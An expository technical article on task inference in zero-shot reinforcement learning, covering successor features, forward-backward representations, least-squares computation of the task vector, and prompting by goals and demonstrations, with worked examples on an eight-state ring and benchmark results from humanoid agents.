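# Task inference at test time in zero-shot reinforcement learning, and how it fails

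## Agents trained for every reward function

Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent without rewards so that it can act well on a reward function revealed later, with no further learning or planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer first specifies a reward and the agent then trains on it, often for millions of steps. A new reward means training again from scratch. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, describe the aim as a "controllable" agent that could immediately carry out a command such as fetching an object while keeping out of some area.

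Such a pretrained agent is usually called a behavioral foundation model. It contains a family of policies, or rules for acting, and a short list of numbers, the task vector z, selects one of them. Task inference computes this vector at test time from labeled examples of the reward, a goal, a demonstration or some other prompt. The vector is the only way to specify to the agent what the user wants. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a behavioral foundation model as an agent that provides near-optimal policies for any reward function in one given dynamical system, with little or no extra computation. This definition covers new tasks but not a new body or new physics.

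The phrase "no further learning or planning" is slightly imprecise. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out fine-tuning and explicit planning because both create behavior that the trained model does not already contain. They treat methods that search among stored policies at test time as borderline. Under their strict standard, the computation needed to pick a policy must not grow with the number of stored policies.

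### States, rewards and the value of an action

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds or a square on a board. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and the environment then moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy π assigns an action to every state. A reward function r assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number each time it arrives there. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) treats a reward function and a task as the same thing, which is standard in this field.

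The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward counts fully on the next step, γ times as much on the step after, then γ² and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 10. The value function Q gives the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

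Q(s, a) = expected value of r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …

where s₁, s₂, s₃ are the states that follow. One fact about Q does most of the work in the theory of zero-shot agents. If a policy already picks, in every state, the action that its own Q ranks highest, then no other policy earns a higher return on that reward.

A simple example is a world with eight states, numbered 0 to 7 and arranged in a ring, so that 7 is next to 0. The agent can step left (to the next lower number), step right (to the next higher) or stay. Touati and colleagues discuss a similar ring with only left and right moves. The stay action is added here so that the agent can remain in a state it has reached.

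### Where a policy goes and what it finds there

Suppose the agent starts in state 1, steps right, and then follows the policy of taking the short way to state 3 and staying there. It visits state 2 once and then remains in state 3 forever. With γ = 0.9, its discounted count of visits is 1 for state 2, 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for state 3, and 0 for the other six states. This table of counts is the successor measure M. Peter Dayan introduced the idea for finite environments in 1993, and later work extended it to continuous ones, where the counts in M are of visits to regions.

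No reward entered that calculation. To get the value of stepping right, multiply each count by the reward in that state and add up:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′), summed over all states s′

or, in matrix form, Q = M r. If state 3 pays 1 and everything else pays nothing, the value is 9. If state 2 pays 5 and state 3 costs 1, it is 5 − 9 = −4. The counts stay the same while the rewards change, so value splits into one factor for where a policy goes and another for what the user rewards there. An agent can learn M before anyone has chosen r.

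M shows how well one particular policy would do on any reward, but it doesn't identify the best policy for each reward. On the ring, one could store M for all 3⁸ = 6,561 deterministic policies and search the list. Touati and colleagues similarly note that a designer who ignores practicality could list all possible rewards to some precision and learn a policy for each. For anything larger than a toy problem, an agent needs a way to share what it learns between tasks.

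### Features and a family of policies

All tasks share a feature map φ, which turns each state into d numbers. Each task has a vector z that gives a weight to each number. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results gives the state's reward, φ(s)ᵀz. The rewards that some z can produce exactly form the span of the features.

The successor features ψ of a policy are the expected discounted sum of the features of the states it visits, φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …. They serve the same purpose as M in compressed form. If the reward is φ(s)ᵀz, the value of an action is ψᵀz, because weighting the features by z before summing gives the same result as weighting them afterward.

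Each z has its own policy π_z, which picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz, where ψ(s, a, z) denotes the successor features of π_z. In training, the algorithm draws a random z, treats φ(s)ᵀz as the reward, uses recorded transitions to improve ψ and π_z on that reward, and then repeats with a new z. The agent therefore trains on randomly generated rewards, which carry no information about the tasks it will face later. Di Ventura and colleagues call such training "pseudo reward-free".

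The guarantee that comes with this scheme goes back to work by Borsa and colleagues in 2018. Assuming perfect training, whenever the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy with those weights is the best possible one:

if r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw in every state, then π_w is optimal for r.

This is because, by the fact about Q given earlier, ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw is exactly the Q-function of π_w for this reward, and π_w by definition picks the action with the highest Q-value.

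### Two features for eight goals

On the ring, let φ(s) = (cos 2πs/8, sin 2πs/8), which spaces the states evenly around a circle. If the task vector is z = φ(3), the feature vector of state 3, the agent pursues the reward in the last row of the table.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos 2πs/8 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| sin 2πs/8 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
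| φ(s)ᵀφ(3) | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 |

The reward is highest at state 3 and decreases on both sides to the opposite state. An agent that takes the shortest path to state 3 and stays there gets the highest reward reachable at every step, so this policy is optimal for any discount factor. From state 1, the three actions compare as follows, again with γ = 0.9.

| Action in state 1 | States that follow | ψ | Value ψᵀz |
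|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2, 3, 3, 3, … | (−6.36, 7.36) | 9.71 |
| stay | 1, 2, 3, 3, … | (−5.02, 7.33) | 8.74 |
| left | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | (−3.52, 6.60) | 7.16 |

The same two features work for all eight goals, not only state 3. For any goal g, the reward φ(s)ᵀφ(g) equals cos(2π(s − g)/8), which is the same curve shifted around the ring to peak at g. Using one feature per state would require eight features. Touati and colleagues note that the saving grows with the number of dimensions, and that four features are enough for all n² goals on an n × n grid.

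The reward a user would naturally write for "go to state 3" is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. This reward is not in the span, because no weighted sum of one sine and one cosine produces a single spike. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for it, but the policy is still optimal because the slope leads to the same state as the spike. Being in the span is thus sufficient for optimal behavior but not always necessary. However, a reward function on the ring is a list of eight freely chosen numbers, and two features cover only a two-dimensional subspace of those lists.

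The choice of features matters as much as how many there are. If φ(s) were the state's number, the agent could pursue the highest or lowest number possible, but no task vector would make it go to state 3 and stay there.

### Forward-backward representations

Successor features leave open where φ should come from. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) lists this as one of their two drawbacks, next to the restriction to the span. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, answered with the forward-backward representation, FB for short, which learns the features and the policies together from a single criterion. It approximates the successor measure by a product:

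M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ρ(s′)

The forward map F turns a state, an action and a task vector into d numbers that summarize where π_z will lead. The backward map B turns a future state into d numbers that summarize how agents reach it. ρ is the distribution of states in the training data, so FᵀB only has to represent how a policy's state visits differ from that distribution.

On the ring, if the data cover all eight states equally, ρ is 1/8 everywhere, and for the step from 1 towards 3 the product FᵀB should be 8 for state 2, 72 for state 3 and 0 elsewhere. With d = 2 and the sine and cosine as B, the product can only be one smooth wave around the ring. Touati and Ollivier observed something similar in their experiments, where the representation preserved long-range behavior but blurred rewards locally.

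Training relies on a consistency condition: the visits a policy will make from a state consist of the next state plus γ times the visits it will make from that next state. The algorithm takes a recorded transition, a random task vector and an unrelated state from the data, and adjusts F and B until the two sides of this condition agree. As with successor features, π_z then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

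Put the product into Q = M r and the reward collapses into d numbers, the average over ρ of r(s)B(s). Touati and Ollivier proved that if the product matches M exactly, these numbers are the right task vector for any bounded reward:

with z = E_ρ[r(s)B(s)], the policy π_z is optimal for r, and its value is Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

This guarantee, unlike the one for successor features, isn't restricted to rewards in a span, but it requires an exact solution. Touati and Ollivier showed that one exists in a finite environment once d is large enough, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, proved that it needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The ring needs 24 dimensions, or 8 if rewards depend only on the state, which is no fewer than one feature per state would need. A continuous environment needs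 infinitely many. With any finite d, as Touati and colleagues concede, FB guarantees optimal policies only for rewards in the span of B. They also showed that F is the successor features of φ(s) = (E_ρ[BBᵀ])⁻¹B(s), a rescaled version of B. Both kinds of agent therefore pursue a reward of the form φ(s)ᵀz, and both have a guarantee only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

The effect of approximation error is less settled. Touati and Ollivier proved that if FᵀB misses its target by at most ε on average, the selected policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 30ε and the best possible return is 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below a third. For comparison, the ring has targets as large as 72. Zheng and colleagues proved that when d is too small, there are rewards for which the predicted values are wrong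 by an arbitrarily large amount. The two results are compatible because a small d can keep ε from being small. Neither result determines how the agent will act, since wrong values can still rank the actions correctly, as the spike on the ring shows.

Zheng and colleagues also questioned whether FB training converges. F and the policies depend on each other, so the standard convergence proof does not apply. Their simpler variant learns the representation for one fixed policy, then improves on that policy in a single step. It scored 24% higher than FB on average across ten control domains, which suggests that part of FB's error in practice comes from optimization and would remain with a larger d.

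The training data also limit what an agent can do. Jeen deleted every leftward action from a navigation dataset and trained FB on the rest. The agent overestimated the value of actions it had never seen and failed to reach either of two goals. A version that lowers its value estimates for unseen actions reached both.

### From simulated walkers to real robots

Most of the recent evidence comes from three test suites. ExORL provides logs of reward-free exploration for the simulated bodies of DeepMind Control, with tasks such as walking, running and flipping. OGBench covers goal-directed navigation and manipulation, with joint readings or camera images as input, and scores an agent by its success rate. HumEnv simulates a human body with 23 actuated parts and has 45 rewards to maximize, 50 poses to reach and a library of motions to follow. Tu, Chiang and colleagues test on all three in *Task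 Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026).

An earlier benchmark, from a 2023 paper by Touati and colleagues, made the approach widely known. They compared 11 methods: FB, and successor features with ten different choices of φ. The 13 tasks came from four environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. They trained nearly every method on three separate exploration logs, with ten random seeds each and d = 50 (100 in the maze). They revealed the task only after training, by providing 10,000 states with reward labels or, in the maze, by specifying the goal. For comparison, they trained TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, separately for each task on the same logs with the true rewards added.

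Averaged over all tasks and logs, FB reached 81% of TD3's score. Features built from the Laplacian of the environment, a matrix that records which states neighbor which, came second at 74%. On a ring, the main eigenfunctions of this matrix are the sine and cosine. The other recipes did well on some tasks and badly on others. The clearest failure was in the maze, where several recipes had no reason to learn anything beyond the agent's (x, y) position. Position is a good description of the state, but these recipes could not reach goals, because a weighted sum of x and y rises steadily in one direction and so can never single out a spot in the middle. All four environments were deterministic, and the paper describes its experiments as small-scale.

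In later work on feature learning, Nakshbandi (*Sparse-TD-JEPA*, 2026) added a one-line penalty that concentrates the useful information in fewer features, and reported the best average among established zero-shot methods in nine of 13 domains.

The bodies these agents control have changed more. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced HumEnv and Meta Motivo, an FB agent that also learns from motion-capture recordings to keep its movements human-like. On the 45 rewards, Meta Motivo achieved 61% of the return of TD3, which was trained from scratch on each one. Despite TD3's higher return, fifty human evaluators judged that the two agents solved the reward tasks about equally often, and that Meta Motivo moved more naturally in 83% of cases.

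*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) then put an FB agent on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, the first that users could prompt with rewards, poses or motions without retraining. By October 2026, *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had added a depth camera, so that the same task vector produces different steps on different terrain. The same month, *I-BFM* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to handling objects, with a single policy that carries, pushes and kicks boxes. The policy completed 94.3% of carrying trials under normal conditions and 89.3% after the robot had fallen over, compared with 1.3% after a fall for a baseline that relies on a planner.

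The phrase "without rewards" describes these robots only loosely, because their training includes motion recordings and auxiliary rewards for smooth or safe movement, though no reward for the tasks themselves. People also still specify much of what the robots do. For carrying a box, Han and colleagues wrote separate rewards for grasping and lifting, transporting, lowering and releasing. They computed a task vector from each reward and had the system switch between the vectors according to the object's distance, its contact with the hands and the task's progress.

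## Computing the task vector from reward-labeled states

The usual way to turn a reward into a task vector is linear regression. Someone provides the true reward for a sample of states, and a least-squares fit finds the z whose reconstructed reward, r̂(s) = φ(s)ᵀz, comes closest to it. As of October 2026, Tu and colleagues still described ordinary least squares as the most common solver. The procedure has six steps:

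1. Draw N states from the data on which the agent trained.
2. Label each state s with its reward r(s).
3. Compute the features φ(s) of each state, which gives a table with N rows and d columns.
4. Solve for the z that minimizes the average squared gap between r(s) and φ(s)ᵀz.
5. Rescale z to a fixed length, usually √d.
6. Run the policy π_z, with z held constant for the whole task.

With 10,000 labels and 50 features, step 4 solves 50 linear equations in 50 unknowns, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A second task can use the same states and features, but every state needs a new label.

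### The least-squares solution

Let E stand for the average over the labeled states. The quantity to minimize is E[(r(s) − φ(s)ᵀz)²]. Setting its derivative with respect to z to zero gives E[φφᵀ] z = E[φr], and therefore

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr].

Each entry of the vector E[φr] measures how closely one feature is associated with the reward. The d × d matrix E[φφᵀ] measures how much the features overlap. Papers in this field call it the covariance of the features, although the means aren't subtracted. Multiplying E[φr] by the inverse of this matrix corrects for the overlap. Otherwise, two features with nearly the same values would both get full credit for the same reward.

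If the reward is a linear combination of the features and the labeled states are varied enough for the inverse to exist, the least-squares fit recovers the reward's exact weights, and the optimality guarantee for successor features applies. If the reward is not a linear combination of the features, the derivation does not show that minimizing the squared error leads to the best policy.

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) gives a partial justification, which assumes that the reward in each state is an independent random draw, or "white noise". Many reward functions lead to the same z, and the agent has to use one policy for all of them. Ollivier proved that their average is exactly φ(s)ᵀz, so the policy that is optimal for φ(s)ᵀz also does best on average across them. The result does not hold in general for other kinds of tasks, such as reaching a randomly chosen goal.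 White noise is also an odd model of the tasks people set, since a robot that earns a reward for standing upright in one pose will normally earn about as much in a slightly different pose.

### A goal at state 0

On the ring of eight states, suppose the user wants the agent to go to state 0, and labels state 0 with reward 1 and the other seven states with reward 0. The features are again φ(s) = (cos 2πs/8, sin 2πs/8). Over the eight states, the squared cosines average ½, the squared sines average ½, and the products of cosine and sine average 0, so multiplying a vector by the inverse of E[φφᵀ] doubles it. Only state 0 contributes to E[φr], which is (1, 0)/8 = (0.125, 0). Doubling this gives z = (0.25, 0).

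| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstructed reward φ(s)ᵀz | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

The fit describes the reward poorly. The goal gets 0.25 instead of 1, its two neighbors get a reward that the user never gave them, and three states on the far side get a penalty. The mean squared error is 0.094, only a quarter less than the 0.125 from predicting zero reward everywhere.

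The policy is still correct, as it was for state 3, because the reconstructed reward decreases on both sides of the goal. The three possible first steps from state 2, with γ = 0.9, compare as follows.

| First step from state 2 | Value under the reconstructed reward | Value under the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| left | 2.43 | 9.00 |
| stay | 2.18 | 8.10 |
| right | 1.79 | 7.29 |

The values in the middle column are about a quarter of the true ones, but they rank the actions in the same order, and the policy depends only on that order.

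The peak is low because, on a ring of n states, the single rewarded state makes up only 1/n of the average. The same calculation then gives z = (2/n, 0), so with 1,000 states the reconstructed reward at the goal would be 0.002. A rarer goal therefore makes z shorter without changing its direction.

### The forward-backward average

A forward-backward agent can do without the matrix inversion. Its task vector is the average of the backward map B, weighted by the reward: z = E[r(s)B(s)]. This looks like a different estimator, but over the full training distribution ρ it gives the same vector as least squares. Write C for E_ρ[BBᵀ]. FB agents have the features φ = C⁻¹B, as Touati and colleagues showed, and putting these into the least-squares formula gives

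E[φφᵀ] = C⁻¹ C C⁻¹ = C⁻¹

E[φr] = C⁻¹ E[rB]

z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr] = C C⁻¹ E[rB] = E[rB].

On the ring, with the cosine and sine as B, C is ½ times the identity matrix and φ is 2B. Both formulas give z = (0.125, 0) for the goal at state 0. This is half the earlier vector because the features are now twice as long, and the reconstructed reward is unchanged.

The derivation uses the same average throughout, so it works only if the labeled states have the same covariance as the training data. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, wrote out the least-squares solution for an arbitrary labeled set D:

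z = C C_D⁻¹ E_D[rB],

where C_D is the covariance of B over the labeled states and E_D is the average over them. The FB average leaves out the factor C C_D⁻¹. In effect, least squares corrects for the overlap among features in the labeled set itself, whereas the FB average relies on a correction that training has already built into the agent for its own data. If thousands of labels come at random from the training data, C_D is close to C and the two vectors nearly agree. They can differ greatly if the labels are few or come from one part of the environment.

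For example, let the true reward on the ring be cos(2πs/8), which is in the span and peaks at state 0. Suppose the user labels only states 1 and 2, with rewards 0.71 and 0. Least squares finds the one vector that fits both labels, z = (0.5, 0), and the agent correctly goes to state 0, even though the user did not label it. The FB average is (0.25, 0.25), which points to state 1. As Ollivier noted, the least-squares vector for a reward in the span does not depend on where the labels come from. Touati and Ollivier therefore required that the FB average run over the same distribution that the agent trained on.

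Correcting the FB average requires no extra labels, because C depends only on the states. Rupf and colleagues computed C once after training, from 50,000 unlabeled states. The uncorrected average has the practical advantage of giving an answer even for a single label, whereas least squares has no unique solution with fewer than d independent labels. Rupf and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a small penalty on the length of z to the quantity they minimize.

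### Why implementations rescale z

Doubling every reward doubles z and the value of every action, but the order of the actions stays the same. The policy therefore depends only on the direction of z. On the ring, z = (1, 0) would reproduce the reward of 1 at state 0 exactly, but its average squared gap would be 0.375, four times that of the least-squares solution. The agent would behave identically with either vector because both point in the same direction.

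In principle, then, rescaling is unnecessary. In practice, the policy is a neural network that takes z as an input, and it may respond badly to inputs unlike those in its training. Touati and colleagues drew half of their training vectors at random from the sphere of radius √d, where a typical component is about 1 in size, and computed the other half from randomly chosen goal states. They scaled all of them to length √d before passing them to the networks. A vector of length 0.002 at test time would be far outside this range, so the procedure replaces z by

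√d · z / ‖z‖.

For the goal at state 0, this turns (0.25, 0) into (1.41, 0). The length √d is a convention, and Tu and colleagues use length 1 in their own method.

Rescaling is useful because it removes the effect of how rare a goal is. It also preserves the proportions between rewards within a task, so if state 0 has reward 1 and state 3 has reward 2, raising only one of them changes the vector's direction. But rescaling discards the overall scale of the rewards. Suppose the user has no task for the agent, and a sensor that should read 0 in all eight states wrongly reads 0.001 in state 5. Least squares gives a vector of length 0.00025 that points to state 5. Rescaling increases the length to 1.41, and the agent goes to state 5 and stays there, as it would if the label had been 1.

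Normalizing z does no harm if the labels are exact, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy. If the labels are noisy, the length of z relative to the noise indicates how well the labels determine its direction, which is all the policy receives. Rupf and colleagues, whose method tracks its uncertainty about the reward, therefore keep an estimate at its original scale and normalize only the vector they give to the policy.

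Researchers usually test these agents by their average return over a range of tasks, but train them on other criteria. Training directly for that average would not make the policy more cautious either. Ollivier proved that the best policy for a given z would then be the optimal policy for the average of all reward functions that lead to z, even if the computation of z is noisy. The agent would have reason to hedge between two tasks that the labels don't distinguish only if averaging their rewards favored a compromise.

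### When every label is zero

If all labels are 0, then E[φr] = 0 and z = 0, a vector with no direction. The rescaling formula, which Nakshbandi applies directly to the least-squares solution, then divides zero by zero. Plain division produces invalid numbers, which would probably stop the program or at least show that something is wrong. PyTorch's standard normalization function sets a minimum for the divisor, so it returns the zero vector instead.

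When z = 0, every action has value 0, so the theory gives no reason to choose one over another. A robot's policy network will still output some movement, even though z = 0 was never an input during training. The ordinary procedure gives the user no way to specify "no task", because no vector of length √d represents it.

All-zero labels can easily occur by accident, when the sample misses a rare goal. Nonzero labels can have the same effect because, as Touati and Ollivier pointed out, an FB agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as 0, however large it is.

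### What the procedure takes for granted

The optimality guarantee depends on conditions that a user may not be able to check, including that the labeled states come from the training distribution. Least squares does not need this condition for rewards in the span, as the example with two labels showed, but it does for other rewards. Without it, adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behavior, although it should not, since it adds the same amount to the return of every policy. With all eight states labeled, changing the labels to 0 for the goal and −1 for the other states again gives z = (0.25, 0). If the user labels only states 0, 1 and 2, however, the constant matters. With 1 for the goal and 0 for the others, least squares gives z = (0.75, −0.25), and the agent still goes to state 0. With 0 for the goal and −1 for the others, it gives z = (−0.10, −1.10), and the agent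 goes to state 6.

The reward must also be a function of the state, so that one can label a state without knowing how the agent got there. The task "go to state 3, then to state 0" cannot be expressed as a reward on the eight states of the ring. The state would also have to include whether the agent had already visited state 3, which would double the number of states. The simulated walker can be rewarded for speed because its state includes velocities as well as positions. Touati and Ollivier originally defined rewards on state-action pairs, which also allows a task to penalize effort, while Touati and colleagues used only the state for simplicity.

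Designers sometimes know in advance that rewards will depend on only part of the state. Touati and Ollivier showed that B can then take just that part as input while F still receives the full state. They trained an agent to play Ms. Pac-Man from screen images, with B receiving only the character's position. The task vector then has less to describe, but users can specify only tasks whose rewards depend on position alone.

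Finally, the reward must be in the span of the features, unless its best reconstruction happens to peak at the right state, as it does for the goal at state 0.

### How many labels, and at what cost

Touati and colleagues used 10,000 labels per task, about 0.2% of the five million transitions in their training data for most environments. Rupf and colleagues used 50,000 labels, out of ten million transitions, for the reference agent they compared their method with, and described this as standard practice. The number may be larger for humanoids. Meta distributes a version of its Meta Motivo agent with a 2.8-gigabyte file called "buffer_inference_500000", which suggests a set of half a million states for task inference.

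These numbers are hard to reconcile with the term "zero-shot". Touati and colleagues reserve "truly zero-shot" for tasks that the user gives as an explicit function, and call inference from reward samples "few-shot, zero-planning". *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that the approach is by design unsuited to zero-shot generalization in the usual sense, which requires an agent to do well at a new task on the first attempt with no prior data about it.

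The distinction hardly matters in simulation, because labeling takes almost no effort. The reward is a short program that can label 50,000 stored states as easily as ten. For instance, it might read a cheetah's forward speed and return a reward proportional to it, up to 10 meters per second. Rupf and colleagues see two obstacles outside simulation. The original training data may be proprietary or otherwise unavailable, which leaves the user without states to label. Labeling can also take a lot of work, especially for agents that work from camera images, because it is hard to judge success from a single image. At five seconds per image, a person would need about 14 hours to label 10,000 images for one task, and about 69 hours to label 50,000.

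Some rewards cannot be computed for stored states. One example, from *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), is direct feedback from a user, which the agent can observe only by acting. For such cases, Touati and Ollivier proposed running the exploration policy again for a while and averaging r(s)B(s) over the states it visits. More recent methods choose where to collect labels so that they need fewer. Touati and Ollivier also suggested training a reward model on whatever observations are available and using its predictions as labels. This saves human effort, but any systematic error in the reward model enters the task vector, and labeling more states with the same model does not remove it.

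## Reading the task from a goal, a demonstration, a comparison or a sentence

A user who cannot label thousands of states can instead give the agent a goal state, a demonstration, a comparison between two clips or a sentence. The agent uses a different method to turn each kind of prompt into the task vector z. Some reward function would have produced the same vector, so the prompt works only if that implied reward leads to the behavior the user wants.

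*CrossBFM* (2026), a method for transferring a humanoid agent's behaviors to robots with other bodies, still uses the standard formulas for goals, motions and rewards. All three depend only on the backward map B, so a new robot can accept all three kinds of prompt once it has a backward map that matches the original agent's.

### A goal state

For a goal state g, the task vector is z = B(g). The implied reward is 1/ρ(g) at the goal and 0 everywhere else. With this reward, only the goal contributes to the average in the FB formula z = E_ρ[r(s)B(s)], which gives ρ(g) · 1/ρ(g) · B(g) = B(g). On the ring, with the cosine and sine as B, the goal at state 0 gives z = (1, 0). This vector has the same direction as the one from eight labels, but computing it takes a single evaluation of B and doesn't depend on a sample that might omit a rare goal.

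The agent in effect pursues the reward B(s)ᵀC⁻¹B(g), where C is the covariance of B. This reward is not always highest at g, but it is if C is the identity matrix and all the vectors B(s) have the same length, because the inner product of two vectors of equal length is largest when they coincide. Both conditions hold roughly in practice, because training pushes C towards the identity and many implementations scale the outputs of B to a common length. Even so, the agent cannot tell apart two states for which B is nearly the same.

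A goal state also specifies everything about the situation, including details the user doesn't care about. Suppose the ring has a lamp whose switch is at state 6, and the user's picture of state 3 happens to show the lamp on. The agent is in state 2 and the lamp is off. With an exact representation, the agent walks four steps to the switch, presses it and walks three steps to state 3, although the user only wanted it to take one step to the right.

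The state of the simulated humanoid in HumEnv has 358 numbers, including 144 linear and angular velocities. To specify a goal state with a raised right hand, a user must also choose a position for the left foot. Leaving details out can cause problems too. Tirinzoni and colleagues compared their Meta Motivo agent with a planner that had access to the true simulator and ignored velocities when aiming for a pose. The planner reached 73% of the goals and Meta Motivo 48%, but Meta Motivo stayed closer to the goals over time because the planner could not hold a stable pose.

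Averaging B over several acceptable goals doesn't reliably work. If the user would accept either state 0 or state 2, the average of B(0) and B(2) points to state 1, which the user did not ask for. For states 0 and 4, the average is zero.

Goals that were rare in training cause a different problem. FB training divides the successor measure by ρ, so rare states have very large targets. If state 3 made up only a thousandth of the data, its target would rise from the earlier 72 to 9,000, and the algorithm would have few samples to learn it from. B(3) would then likely be inaccurate, but you couldn't tell from the vector. B is a neural network that returns a vector for any input, even a pose the body cannot reach, and rescaling gives all of these vectors the same length.

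Unreachable goals are unlikely to explain Meta Motivo's 48%, because Tirinzoni and colleagues chose 50 stable poses by hand, and TD3 reached 98% of them when trained separately for each one. A much larger version of Meta Motivo reached 66%. The choice of goals also matters. In simulated tests of the BFM-Zero agent by Li and colleagues, the average error in joint positions was 1.10 for poses from one motion library and 1.47 for poses from another. Li and colleagues use B(g) as a first guess, then search nearby vectors for one that holds the pose better.

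### Averaging a demonstration

A demonstration is a sequence of states, such as a recorded human motion, usually without the actions that produced it. The simplest formula, from Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, takes the average of B over these states. Let ρ_e(s) be the share of the demonstration spent in state s. If the reward is r(s) = ρ_e(s)/ρ(s), the FB formula gives

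z = Σ ρ(s) · (ρ_e(s)/ρ(s)) · B(s) = Σ ρ_e(s) B(s), summed over all states s,

which is the average of B over the demonstration. The formula therefore rewards the agent for being in any state that the demonstrator visited, in proportion to the time spent there and in inverse proportion to how common the state was in training.

Suppose the demonstrator walks from state 0 through state 1 to state 2. The average of (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) is z = (0.57, 0.57), which points to state 1.

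| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied reward ρ_e/ρ | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconstructed reward φ(s)ᵀz | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 0 | −1.14 | −1.61 | −1.14 | 0 |

An agent that starts in state 0 takes one step and stops at state 1. If it starts in state 2, it walks backward to state 1. The reverse demonstration, from 2 to 0, gives the same vector, since an average does not depend on the order of its terms. A demonstration that never leaves state 1 gives a vector with the same direction and therefore the same policy.

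More features would not restore the order. Even with an exact representation, the agent would maximize the implied reward in the middle row of the table, which is the same in all three states, so it could stay in state 0 forever and still be optimal.

The result also depends on how long the recording continues after the demonstrator arrives. If the states are 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, the vector still points closest to state 1. With one more time step in state 2, it points closest to state 2.

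Pirotta and colleagues acknowledge that the formula ignores order, but they did not find this a problem in their experiments because the states included velocities. A walker moving forward passes through different states from one moving backward, even if its postures are the same. Where velocities aren't enough, they suggest training B on pairs of successive states. On the ring, the demonstration would then reward the moves from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and an exact agent would walk in the right direction. After reaching state 2, though, it would step back to state 1 and repeat the last move to collect more reward. It would stay in state 2 only if the demonstration included a time step of standing still there.

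### Following a demonstration step by step

Tracking avoids the average by changing the task vector as the agent moves. At time t, the agent receives z_t = B(s_{t+k}), where s_{t+k} is the demonstrator's state at time t+k. With k = 1 on the ring, the vector points first to state 1 and then to state 2, where the agent stops. Tracking can also reproduce loops and changes of direction, which no single task vector on the ring can do.

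For humanoids, Li and colleagues and *CrossBFM* sum B over a short window of upcoming states. If the window covers the current state and the next two, the three vectors for the walk from 0 to 2 point first to state 1, then halfway between 1 and 2, and finally to state 2. Summing loses the order of states within each window, but moving the window restores it. Meta Motivo successfully tracked 83% of 990 motions outside its training data, compared with 94% for PHC, a tracking method trained separately on each motion.

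However, tracking copies a particular path. It can follow only one demonstration at a time, may not continue the behavior after the recording ends, and doesn't give the agent a policy it can reuse elsewhere.

Pirotta and colleagues also derived four other ways to compute a single z from a demonstration. The first three search for it by trial and improvement:

- **Behavioral cloning** finds the z whose policy would most probably have chosen the demonstrator's actions. It requires a record of those actions. On the ring, two steps to the right fit a policy that goes to state 2 and one that goes to state 3 equally well.
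- **Feature matching** compares the future features that F predicts for π_z with those the demonstrator actually encountered, starting from each state in the recording.
- **Bellman matching** checks one step at a time whether the visits predicted for π_z are consistent with the demonstrator's moves.
- **The capped average** replaces the reward ρ_e/ρ with ρ_e/(ρ + ρ_e), which cannot exceed 1. It has a closed formula and needs no search.

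In tests of these methods, the agent received one demonstration for each of 21 tasks, which used a maze or a simulated walker, cheetah or quadruped. The score is the agent's return as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

| Method | Can distinguish a walk from its reverse on the ring | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, 10 steps ahead | yes | 76.6% |
| Average of B | no | 68.8% |
| Capped average | no | 68.5% |
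| Behavioral cloning | yes | 68.2% |
| Bellman matching | yes | 59.1% |
| Feature matching | yes | 50.9% |

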